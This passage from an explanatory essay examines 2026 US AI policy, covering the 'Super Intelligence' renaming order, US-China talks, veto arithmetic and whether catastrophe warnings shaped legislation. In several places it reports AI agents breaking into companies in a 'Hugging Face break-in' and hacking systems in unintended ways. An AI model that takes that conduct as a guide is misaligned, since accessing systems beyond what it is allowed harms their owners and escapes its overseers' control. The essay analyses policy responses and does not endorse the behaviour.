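None of the three bills had become law by early December. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. The Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they can expect some help from sceptical Republicans,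 but the task will be difficult.

### What "Super Intelligence" means in law

The second order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. According to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one unless Congress or a later order changes the definition.

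That definition comes from an existing law. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives people have set. The US government has therefore given the word most closely associated with takeover a legal meaning that also covers software like Netflix's recommendation system.

A week before the order, Trump complained in a speech to the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order links the new name to the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of AI. He didn't choose the name to frighten people. Bostrom's readers associate the word with losing control, but it can evidently also serve as praise, so its appearance in a policy document is little evidence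 of how worried the government is. The public seems to prefer the old name so far. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

The talks between the United States and China are a rare case of one policy under two names. In May 2026, before the renaming and the Hugging Face break-in, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November.

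Trump claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, liked the new name. China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later, a Chinese spokesman still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

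The US and China agreed to the same talks and the same channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes him using the abbreviation "SI". That name can't explain the commitments, because both sides made the same ones.

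The subjects under discussion changed over the summer. In May, Bessent had stressed keeping powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. By late September, he was also talking about autonomous agents that nobody can control. The break-in is a more likely reason for the change than the new name, though he may have had such agents in mind all along.

### Counting words in hearings and debates

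No one seems to have published a count of how often members of the US Congress or the British Parliament talk about existential risk from AI. Both publish transcripts, so a researcher could produce such a count, but a simple keyword search would give misleading results.

A legislator who says "I don't believe AI will cause human extinction" uses the same words as one who fears it. "Extinction" also appears in debates about wildlife, and "loss of control" in debates about borders. A researcher would have to find passages about AI first, then have people label a sample by the danger described and whether the speaker takes it seriously. A language model could then label the rest, as in the newspaper study that used GPT-4o.

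Attention to present harms could appear to rise or fall depending on whether a study counts hearings or measures their share. Suppose a committee holds 4 hearings on AI in one year, 3 of them about present harms, and 20 the next year, 9 of them about present harms. The number of hearings on present harms has tripled, but their share has fallen from 75% to 45%. A critic of extinction talk could correctly cite the share, and a defender could correctly cite the number. The number probably matters more to a tenant wrongly rejected by a housing program, because each hearing is a chance for someone to change the rule.

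Trump's order has made keyword searches a less reliable measure of official concern about AI takeover in the United States. The term "Super Intelligence" now covers America.gov, a federal website where people can ask a chatbot about government services. After 29 September 2026, a search for the term in federal documents would find passages about services such as passport renewal, which a careless researcher might mistake for a sudden rise in concern.

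### Who gains from talk of catastrophe?

Luccioni and LaCroix think AI companies gain a lot from alarm about AI. Moral panics usually begin with outsiders who condemn some group as a threat to society, but they argue that many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people who build and sell it, and that these warnings also serve as advertising. Strict licensing could also protect the largest companies, because smaller rivals may not be able to afford the paperwork.

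They add that talk of "rogue" AI drew attention away from OpenAI's security failures in the Hugging Face break-in. If so, it didn't stop California from suing the company.

Executives have issued such warnings. AP reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Both signed a nonbinding accord. We would expect dire warnings followed by voluntary promises if executives wanted to look responsible without accepting duties.

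Other evidence fits badly with the theory that talk of catastrophe is simply good for business, since some AI companies have dismissed such talk. In June 2023, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend public attention on extinction. That November, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Both executives were using the distraction hypothesis, which critics of the industry also use.

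Companies have also spent money to prevent the rules that such warnings support. Allies of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have a $125 million political fund that opposes strict regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns on the other side. This opposing spending is hard to explain if the companies are treated as one actor with one interest.

The claim about licensing depends on each law's details. The FRONTIER Act puts its main duties on the largest developers, so it would do little to keep small rivals out. A law that demanded the same expensive audit from every company would fit the claim much better. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also benefit them by reducing competition. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

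A person can believe a warning and also profit from it, so a profit motive doesn't show that the warning is false. Sincerity is easier to judge by whether a company accepts rules that would cost it money, such as one that delays a product it is ready to sell. This evidence is still imperfect, because a company might accept the delay to avoid a lawsuit.

### Why timing cannot settle the matter

The FRONTIER Act appeared three days after OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. A bill with audits, reporting rules and several tiers of duties is very unlikely to have been written in three days. Its sponsors must have started for some reason other than the break-in, though the news may have helped them win attention.

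The longer sequence of events is just as hard to interpret. Before the Accord, AI models became much better at hacking, agents broke into real companies, executives published warnings, lobbyists spent heavily, and an election approached in which data centres were a major issue. All of these could have pushed the White House towards the Accord, and several affected one another. For example, executives may have written about slowing down because of the break-ins, which happened because the models had become more capable.

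The causes of alarm in 2023 are similarly hard to separate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, the pause letter followed about a week later, and Hinton left Google in early May to warn about AI. The Center for AI Safety's statement came at the end of that month. If Britain's government planned its summit because of growing alarm, we can't tell from the dates alone how much of that alarm came from the statement and how much from people trying GPT-4.

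The period in between suggests that warnings alone are not enough to keep policy from reversing. The extinction statement was still public in 2025, with the same famous signatures, when Trump was removing Biden's AI rules.

The words may still have had an effect, because a description and an incident may work together. In a made-up example, a strict AI law has a 5% chance of passing in a normal year. Warnings alone raise this to 8%, and an incident alone raises it to 15%, because legislators see it as an ordinary security failure. With both, the chance is 50%, because legislators have already heard that AI systems might escape control and now think they have seen it happen. In this example, there is no good way to say whether the warnings or the incident caused the law. Someone who looked only at years without an incident would think the warnings had almost no effect.

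A document's contents can be better evidence of what prompted it than its date. The Accord asks companies to make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is very close to what happened in July, and an agreement inspired only by general warnings about superintelligence would be unlikely to single it out. Early drafts would be even better evidence. If the clause was missing from a June draft but present in an August one, there would be a strong case that the incident prompted it. If it was already there in June, the incident can't have been the reason for it.

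Campaigners could test the effect of their own words fairly cheaply. Suppose ControlAI had 200 legislators left to brief and could see only 100 before the summer. It could choose those 100 at random and brief the others in the autumn. Both groups would read the same news and meet the same lobbyists in the meantime, so if the first group asked many more questions about AI or signed more amendments, the briefings would be the likely cause. Legislators in the two groups might talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. But even a rough result would be better evidence of how a description influences lawmakers than another timeline of speeches and bills.
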